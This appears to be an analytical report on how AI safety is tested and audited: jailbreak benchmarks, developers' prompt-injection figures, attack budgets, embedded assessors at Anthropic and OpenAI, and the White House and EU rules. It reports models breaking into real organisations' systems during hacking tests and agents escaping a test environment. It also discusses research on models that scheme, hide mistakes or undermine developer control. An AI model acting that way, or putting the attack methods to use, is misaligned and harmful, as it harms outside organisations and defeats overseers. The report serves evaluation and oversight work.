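The group left out environmental impact, which it considered untestable, and bias, which it is still learning to measure. The benchmark also doesn't check whether medical advice is correct. A chatbot passes the specialised advice test if it adds a disclaimer. Each test is one message and one answer, so the benchmark can't detect harms that build up over a long conversation, such as emotional reliance. Peter Mattson, one of the group's chairs, called the first version "just the beginning" in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024).

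The benchmark also leaves out expert users. Its prompts imitate naive people who ask for something harmful outright and people who know a few simple tricks. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get substantially more unsafe answers.

### Hidden prompts and relative grades

MLCommons bought 24,000 English prompts from three suppliers and divided them at random into two sets, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can practise on the first set, a tenth of which is public. MLCommons keeps the second set secret and uses it for official grades. Developers know which categories to expect but can't train a model on the secret prompts.

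Software judges whether each answer is unsafe. MLCommons then divides the model's share of unsafe answers by the share for a reference model, which is the worse of the two safest models that are small and free to download. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. The last column of the table shows the thresholds in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the first version with attacks.

| Grade | Unsafe answers compared with the reference | Unsafe answers in version 0.5 |
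|---|---|---|
| Excellent | (fixed threshold) | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half as many | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 7.7–23.1% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 23.1–46.3% |
| Poor | Three times as many or more | 46.3% or more |

A model could earn a "Good" grade even if the judge found more than one in five of its answers unsafe. The grade means that the model is about as safe as a good small model of its time, which may not be safe enough for a particular use.

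### The same harms under attack

For version 0.5, MLCommons sent its 1,200 public prompts to 39 text models, first as written and then altered by at least 19 attacks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) reported in *AILuminate Security* that the average share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, so the share of unsafe answers roughly doubled. All 39 models did worse under attack. Thirty-five dropped at least one grade, and six of those dropped two.

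MLCommons and its working group chose attacks that were already publicly known. They told the models' owners which attacks they had used, but did not publish the list or name the models.

Goel and colleagues wrote that the results depend "critically on the choice of tactics". Two attacks had a large effect on the average fall in scores, and one had almost none. Since every attack counted equally, the weak ones made the average fall smaller. If a tester added ten useless attacks to ten strong ones, the average fall would halve without any model becoming safer.

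In a smaller trial with five models that accept images, one attack produced unsafe answers every time from one model and never from another. A tester who knew this could make either model look better by including or dropping that attack.

### A smaller fall in 2026

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) published a system that sorts attacks by how they work into eight categories, divided into seventeen narrower types. MLCommons argued that organisations had been testing against different informal collections of attacks, which made it hard to justify a test's coverage to an auditor.

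MLCommons used it to choose the attacks for version 1.0, which Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, described in October.

| | Version 0.5 (October 2025) | Version 1.0 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Text models | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Original prompts | 1,200 | 264 |
| Harm categories | 12 | 11 |
| Attacks in the results | At least 19 | 11 |
| Unsafe answers without attacks | 20.1% | 11.1% |
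| Unsafe answers with attacks | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 19.8 | 7.6 |

Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models had become much harder to attack, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. The choice of models alone makes a large difference. Unsafe answers rose by about 21 points for the three smaller models, close to the 2025 figure, but the average change for the five larger ones was close to zero.

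Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The models may have recognised the attacks and refused, they may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or the judge may have misread their answers. The results don't show which of these happened.

The choice of attacks makes a similar difference. In the two most effective categories of attack, 35.7% and 32.8% of answers were unsafe, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% in four other categories. With the same models and harms, a benchmark with only those four would have reported an increase of roughly one to four percentage points, and one with only the top two an increase of more than 20. If an attacker can choose the category, the average of 18.7% understates the danger by about half.

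The attacks also changed which harms looked worst. Without attacks, the models gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of prompts about violent crimes and 20.3% of those about sexual content. With attacks, the rates were 16.7% and 17.7%. The 1.6% figure represents only three unsafe answers out of 192, but the rate for indiscriminate weapons also rose, from 3.7% to 17.9%. A model that reliably refuses a plain request may therefore still be easy to trick into answering it.

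MLCommons again took its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and suggestions from the community. It tried different settings for each attack on three models and kept the settings that worked best, which was a sensible way to avoid testing with weak versions. It later found that one of those three models was also among the eight being tested and had helped to generate one of the attacks. That may have made the model look worse than it should, and Maple and colleagues disclosed the overlap.

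They also disclosed two exclusions. They dropped specialised advice because its test checks for a disclaimer, which someone trying to trick a chatbot will ignore anyway. This hardly matters to the result, since removing that category would have changed the fall in version 0.5 by less than a tenth of a point. They also left out the results for a twelfth attack because the judge could not assess the answers properly. The effect of this second exclusion is harder to evaluate, because the attack was the only one in its category and readers can't tell how well it worked.

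The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. When people labelled 859 answers to check it, it had passed 16.4% of the answers they considered unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they considered safe. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers in the test, about twice as many as it did. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge than most, so the judge's error rate on the whole test is unknown. Comparisons between attacks are probably more reliable than the benchmark's percentages, though the judge may also be less accurate on some attacks than on others.

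### Developers' own figures

Developers also publish attack success rates, and they usually choose the attacks, the setting and the number of attempts. Many of these figures are about prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to get an AI system to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the ones it should follow.

OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol vary widely between tests. Attacks that came directly from the user, which another OpenAI model had generated, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Attacks that came through material the model was processing, such as an email or a web page, succeeded 3.77% of the time. On a third test, a set of jailbreaks asking for help with hacking, OpenAI reported that Sol refused only 59% of requests.

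These figures are compatible because they measure different things, and a separate filter may still block a request that the model fails to refuse. But someone who saw only the first figure would think Sol was almost impossible to attack successfully.

Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in the hacking set. Both models were tested on the same set, so this is good evidence of improvement against those attacks. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI also cited outside jailbreak testing when it called the model "significantly more robust".

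Anthropic's figures show how much an attack's success depends on the setting and the number of attempts. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, it reported that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 never worked in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Anthropic could truthfully have published any one of these numbers alone, and it deserves credit for publishing them all.

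According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card gave an attack success rate in coding, against attackers that adapted, of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. The rate in the February card was 0%, so Anthropic's models may have become weaker since then, or the attacks may have become stronger. The comparison within the June card is more useful because both models faced the same test. Anthropic also reported in the June card that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. That evidence is less open to suspicion because Anthropic did not write the test.

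### How a small rate grows with repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, then k attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^k. The table applies this formula to a rate of 1% and to three of the developers' figures.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance after 10 attempts | Chance after 100 attempts |
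|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 3.77% | 31.9% | 97.9% |
| 17.8% | 85.9% | Almost 100% |

Readers therefore need to know what a percentage measures. If 0.41% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If 0.41% is instead the share of test scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, it already accounts for repeated attempts.

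Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. It overestimates success when some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attack always works on two tasks out of ten and never on the other eight. Its success rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after a hundred, but the formula predicts almost 100%. Something like this probably happened with Opus 4.6. Given a 17.8% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts near-certain success after 200 attempts, but Anthropic measured 78.6%.

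A developer can also notice repeated attempts and respond. OpenAI, for example, treats accounts more cautiously if it considers them higher risk.

The formula gives too low a figure when attackers learn from their failures. In a study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval built an automated attacker whose success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of revision. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found that a range of attacks fixed in advance worked at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts per model. Almost all successful jailbreaks came from attackers that adapted. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence about a determined attacker, however many times the tester repeats the list.

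### If no test can cover every attack

People keep inventing new attacks, so every list of them is incomplete. That alone isn't a good reason to dismiss a test, because an incomplete test can still reveal weaknesses and show which of two models better resists the same attacks. Developers can't test every attack, but that doesn't excuse leaving out one they know to be effective or claiming more than their tests support. There are at least three ways to make an incomplete test more informative.

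One option is to name the attacks tested. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34% stated which risks they left out. However, naming each attack precisely would help criminals and let developers train their models against the list. MLCommons compromises by publishing results for categories of attack and letting approved reviewers see the rest. Cisco (2026) similarly proposes that developers publish a success rate for each family of attack with every new model. Cisco sells AI security products, but its proposal is sound because readers could see the highest rate as well as the average. They would still learn nothing about untested families.

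Another approach is to set a budget for the attacker and see what they can achieve with it. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known attacks and used it on four leading models, with requests about hacking and about chemical, biological and other weapons.

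| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

A budget accounts for repeated attempts and lets a developer make a checkable claim, such as "our toolkit found nothing for $14,000". It also rewards the attacker for finding the weakest point, so adding useless attacks can't improve the result the way it can improve an average. But the price applies only to that toolkit. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and found that for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The price will also fall as attack tools improve. A budget doesn't settle which harms to test, either. Maple and colleagues point out that FAR.AI's ranking leaves out self-harm, hate and ordinary crime.

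The third option is to let outsiders choose the attacks, as MLCommons, Gray Swan and FAR.AI did. This deals most directly with the conflict of interest, because the developer can't drop an attack that embarrasses it. But MLCommons tests only single messages, so its scope, like the Swiss rules of engagement, excludes things that real attackers do. A list fixed by outsiders also goes out of date, as a government's fixed question set can.

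Outsiders and developers may also disagree about whether an attack worked. After a researcher shared supposed outputs from Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some had not come from the model and that the rest contained only publicly available general information, SecurityWeek reported. MLCommons avoids some of these disputes by publishing its definition of an unsafe answer.

The three approaches work best together. Outsiders should choose the attacks, because a developer that picks them can make its model look secure even if it fully discloses the budget. The outsiders should state how much they spent and publish the result for each family of attack, so readers can judge how hard they tried. The developer can then add its own tests.

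Outside evaluators still need models they are allowed to attack. MLCommons tested only models with downloadable weights in version 1.0, partly because the terms of service for other models may prohibit this kind of testing. FAR.AI did test commercial models, but a developer that can forbid attacks on its system has some control over the evaluation's scope even if it doesn't choose any of the attacks.

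## How outside assessors' scope is set at Anthropic, at OpenAI and under the White House accord

An outside assessor needs internal records, unreleased models and conversations with employees to learn how a developer trains its models and how the developer's staff use them before release. Only the developer can provide these, so the two sides agree beforehand on what the assessor will examine, what it may see and what it may publish. Any of these terms can keep something out of the final report.

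In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company host embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to the proposal at once, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. At the end of the month, six companies signed an accord with the White House, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The terms that have since become public differ a good deal.

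### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR has worked with developers under several sets of terms. In a pilot with four companies, which it reported on in May 2026, a company could withdraw without any announcement. Suppose five companies join an exercise with that option, and the assessor finds a serious problem at one of them. If that company withdraws unannounced, the assessor can truthfully report that it found no serious problem at any of the four participants. Readers have no way to tell whether this happened.

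The next engagement was much narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed one section of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had taken on the job before Anthropic announced employee-like access and did not have that access.

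Anthropic in effect decided what METR would assess by choosing and defining the danger and assembling the evidence. METR then judged whether the argument held up. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

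To its credit, Anthropic could have blocked this criticism and didn't. Still, how much harm a veto does is hard to judge from published reviews, because vetoed reviews are never published.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much further. Anthropic's risk report had already covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, but this time METR collected evidence and made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half people full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

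METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

In a companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The two differed on whether those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and METR thought it plausible that they had.

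Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing information. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they might help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

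| | October 2026 review | November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's argument about misalignment | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal risk report, extensive company data and about 15 interviews |
| What Anthropic could remove | Any part, or the whole review | Any non-public information |
| What it did remove | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

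METR learned far more in the November assessment than in the October review, even though the October review had fewer redactions. The November assessment also gave readers conclusions that they could not have got from the risk report, though they can't check them properly. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it. A different expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same material.

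Anthropic's reason is believable. Details of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same, and faster progress everywhere is one of the dangers METR was there to assess. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so both its commercial interest and the public interest favor them, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed to the decision.

METR did most of its work for the November assessment before 15 October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gives them office space and company computers, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

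Giving up the veto matters because a company that can only redact confidential facts cannot suppress a conclusion. It can hide the supporting evidence, but the conclusion still comes out, along with a warning that something is missing.

### What the risk report leaves out

When METR reviews a section of Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic has already set the report's scope. The August 2026 report covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It concentrates on catastrophes, so it leaves out more ordinary harms such as false information, as well as large-scale job losses. The misalignment section considers only the most catastrophic outcomes.

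The three dangers do not include help for human hackers, which OpenAI tracks as a separate category. Anthropic tests for this and reports the results in its system cards, but a reader who assumed the risk report listed every danger Anthropic tests for would miss it.

The report also covers only the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, including one known only as "Model 2", which the company used internally and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5 came out after that date. A document that takes weeks to write needs a cut-off, and including an unreleased model was a good decision because the public would otherwise have known nothing about its risks.

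Anthropic lists several limitations in the section on misalignment. For example, models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. These are weaknesses in the evidence about a danger the report does cover, so a reader can't learn from them which other dangers deserved a section.

### An incident that Anthropic's search missed

An outside assessor can expose a gap in scope before starting work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from the summer.

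On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them online. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet.

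To report quickly, Anthropic used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, but the agents missed a set in which the models had also been online. Anthropic noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January 2026.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

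METR did not discover the fourth incident, and Anthropic might have found it anyway. But Anthropic did not realise that the search behind its July statement was too narrow until it had to prepare the records for somebody else. An assessor who receives only material the developer has already selected is less likely to help the developer notice such a gap.

### What OpenAI's four assessors may examine

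In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced four embedded assessors and a protocol with rules on scope, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

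| Assessor | Subject | A limit on the work or its publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run; later, OpenAI's monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
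| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

METR's arrangement with OpenAI sets part of the scope and leaves the rest to METR. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more.

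The largest run is a sensible place to start, but a developer can be wrong about where the danger is, as OpenAI was about the model that attacked Hugging Face. An assessor confined to the part the developer considers most important will not catch that kind of mistake.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any assessor's terms. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They will see selected alignment tests, many records of earlier test and training runs, and OpenAI's written arguments that its training is safe. They can also run some of their own tests.

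Unusually, Transluce's task includes judging the scope of OpenAI's tests. If it sees only some of them, it can tell whether each is any good, but it needs the full list to know which kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI doesn't test for. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so OpenAI can still limit the assessment but can't hide that it has done so.

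The restriction on internal models is a bigger problem. Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but can publish results only about released models. If the internal model deceived people more often than the released ones, the public would not learn that from Transluce's report, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would, because it will receive the full version.

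Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two reports that will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

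The rules on talking to employees are stricter. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may use what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Such a rule has some justification, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it limits Apollo's use of the best source on exclusions, because staff may remember that their team considered a test and dropped it, and there may be no document to prove it.

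NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

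OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These answers are reasonable for a pilot, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access", and Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but considered the promise unfulfilled.

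Transluce takes disagreements with OpenAI first to its contact there, and then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee is meant to be independent of the company's management, but it is part of the OpenAI Foundation, and the procedure includes no outside arbitrator. If Transluce loses a dispute, its main recourse is to tell the public.

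The four projects also leave gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended in September that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: how well a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions apply to those agents, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's assessors will work mostly on alignment and monitoring. None of the four projects has security controls as its main subject, even though the Hugging Face attack, which led to Altman's promise, began when agents broke out of a test environment.

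GovAI also wants assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Transluce's six-week assessment falls far short of that, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller one in early 2027.

### What the White House accord asks of auditors

OpenAI presented its four assessments as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Mowshowitz, who found the claim plausible. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

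The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
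| End of December 2026 | Appoint an external auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

None of these commitments specifies what the auditor must examine. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor to check a single safeguard on a single model, and it would get the same credit as a company that opened all its training records to its auditor. Stan points out that the commitments also set no date by which the auditors must finish.

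The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, which is awkward because an auditor usually compares what a company does with a standard. Each company writes its own internal standards, so an auditor could report truthfully that a company meets them even if they omit a serious danger.

The accord is also unclear about independence. As Anthropic describes it, the companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The December list requires only that the auditor be "external" and applies the word "independent" to the board committee. It does not specify who pays the auditor, whether the auditor may also sell the company other services, or who may dismiss it. In Gujarat, changing arrangements of this kind was enough to make auditors report their readings far more honestly.

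"Auditors or evaluators" is also a broad phrase that could cover an accounting firm that checks whether staff followed a procedure, a laboratory that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons, or METR's team at Anthropic. Each can be useful, but someone who hears only that a company "has an external auditor" won't know which kind it has. Binance's customers had a similar difficulty with the word "audit".

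The accord's vagueness has one advantage, because nobody yet knows how best to audit an AI developer, and a detailed rule written in three months might have forced all six companies to use a poor method. The White House could have kept that flexibility and still required each company to publish what its auditor may examine, what it may not, and who decided, which would place very little burden on the companies.

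### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that readers of the November assessment have to rely on METR's judgement. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that readers should not rely on that judgement.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with such ties from auditing Anthropic.

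The second objection is about money. METR takes no payment from developers but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models, and these can be worth a great deal. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme got its money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

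Gyges also considers METR far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR works at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. Amodei's comparison with bank supervision is therefore overstated, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

METR's work since then partly answers this concern, because it suggests that METR is not only trying to please Anthropic. In October it severely criticised Anthropic's risk report, under terms that let Anthropic block the criticism. In November it thought Anthropic might have crossed a threshold that the company had not said it had crossed, and it told readers how much evidence was missing.

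But both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Its independence would matter most if it had to tell the public that a model was too dangerous while Anthropic wanted to keep using it, which has not happened yet. METR could then lose its access, and Anthropic could redact the reasons.

Free tokens seem a smaller problem than friendships or the risk of losing access. An assessor has to run a model to test it, which is expensive, and Transluce will also use computing power that OpenAI pays for. A fund that all developers paid into could cover these costs without leaving any assessor obligated to the company it assesses.

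Under the conditions Anthropic has set for independence, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has also taken on SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to others, including Hugging Face. Several assessors with different backgrounds would be less likely to have the same loyalties. But Anthropic chose all of them, and its stated conditions do not mention friendships.

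Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also in question. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The reported refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz thought its project looked much like contract work because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience.

### Should the assessor choose?

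An independent assessor is the only party that could set an evaluation's scope, can look inside the company, and has no product to release. It can also change the scope as it learns. Nobody can write a complete list of questions before seeing the company's records, because some questions arise only from reading them.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal would let auditors adjust the scope as issues emerge.

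A hypothetical case illustrates the difference from OpenAI's terms. Suppose METR finds that a model learned to hide its mistakes in the largest training run, and suspects that the behavior came from an earlier, smaller run. Under the terms OpenAI has described, METR can set priorities only within the selected run, so it would have to ask for access to the earlier one. An auditor who could adjust the scope could examine the earlier run without asking.

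Assurance levels would also reduce the vagueness in the White House accord. A company that says only that it has hired an auditor tells the public almost nothing, but one that announced an audit at the lowest of four levels would make clear that more thorough audits exist. Readers would still need to know which dangers the audit covered, because a level measures how deeply the auditor looked.

Developers have good arguments for keeping some control. Every additional person with access to unreleased models and training methods could leak them, deliberately or by accident. Answering an assessor's questions takes staff time away from fixing safety problems. Because all these arrangements are voluntary, a developer that can't limit an assessment may refuse to allow one, which would leave the public with less information than a limited assessment provides.

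These arguments support some limits better than others. The danger of leaks is a good reason to make assessors work on company computers in a company office, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. It is a weaker reason to show them one training run and not another once they are working under those rules. Staff time justifies a limit on the number of interviews, but hardly a list of the employees an assessor may speak to. The threat that companies will refuse to be assessed is real, but it would disappear if the law made assessments compulsory.

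Assessors have their own biases and tend to look for problems they know how to study. Apollo specialises in models that scheme, and METR in what AI agents could do without human control. If each chose freely, they might examine the same few dangers thoroughly and leave out, say, emotional reliance on chatbots, which affects far more people today. A small organisation may also choose a question because it can answer it in six weeks. Letting assessors choose freely therefore works better as an addition to a minimum list than as a replacement for one.

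Assessors also lack agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "auditing" and "verifying" more confidently than the science supports. Developers seldom make claims precise enough for anyone to confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught the model to do well on those tests.

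When choosing what to examine, AI assessors have to make up much of the standard for what counts as enough evidence, while accountants can rely on a long tradition. Two competent AI assessors could therefore choose different questions and reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and work out standards. Anthropic's redactions in November show how hard that will be, because the evidence METR found most useful was largely what Anthropic least wanted its competitors to see.

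## How the EU Code of Practice settled on four required risks

The European Union has fixed part of the scope of safety assessments for many developers, whereas outsiders who assess Anthropic or OpenAI from the inside examine what the company has agreed to. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess "systemic risks". A code of practice names four of these risks that all signatories must assess, and requires them to look for others.

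### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, pose a systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who wrote the safety part of the Code assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have such models.

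A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must be able to spread on a large scale. Under the Act, the Code was to help identify which risks fit this description.

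The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, chose 13 experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the office selected them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The first consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft 354. Developers also had their own workshops with the drafters.

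Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance another way, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. On 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to signing and Meta refused, according to the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

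Meta still has to assess systemic risks under the Act, but the Code's list does not bind it. The AI Office had anticipated this problem in a note in the second draft, where it pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every developer, whether or not they sign the Code. It suggested that the list might therefore belong in its own guidelines, but the list stayed in the Code.

### Four fixed risks and a search for more

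The final text came out in July 2025 and specifies four risks. It is available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

| Required risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks with such weapons much easier, or attacks and accidents much worse |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model |
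| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power or water supplies |
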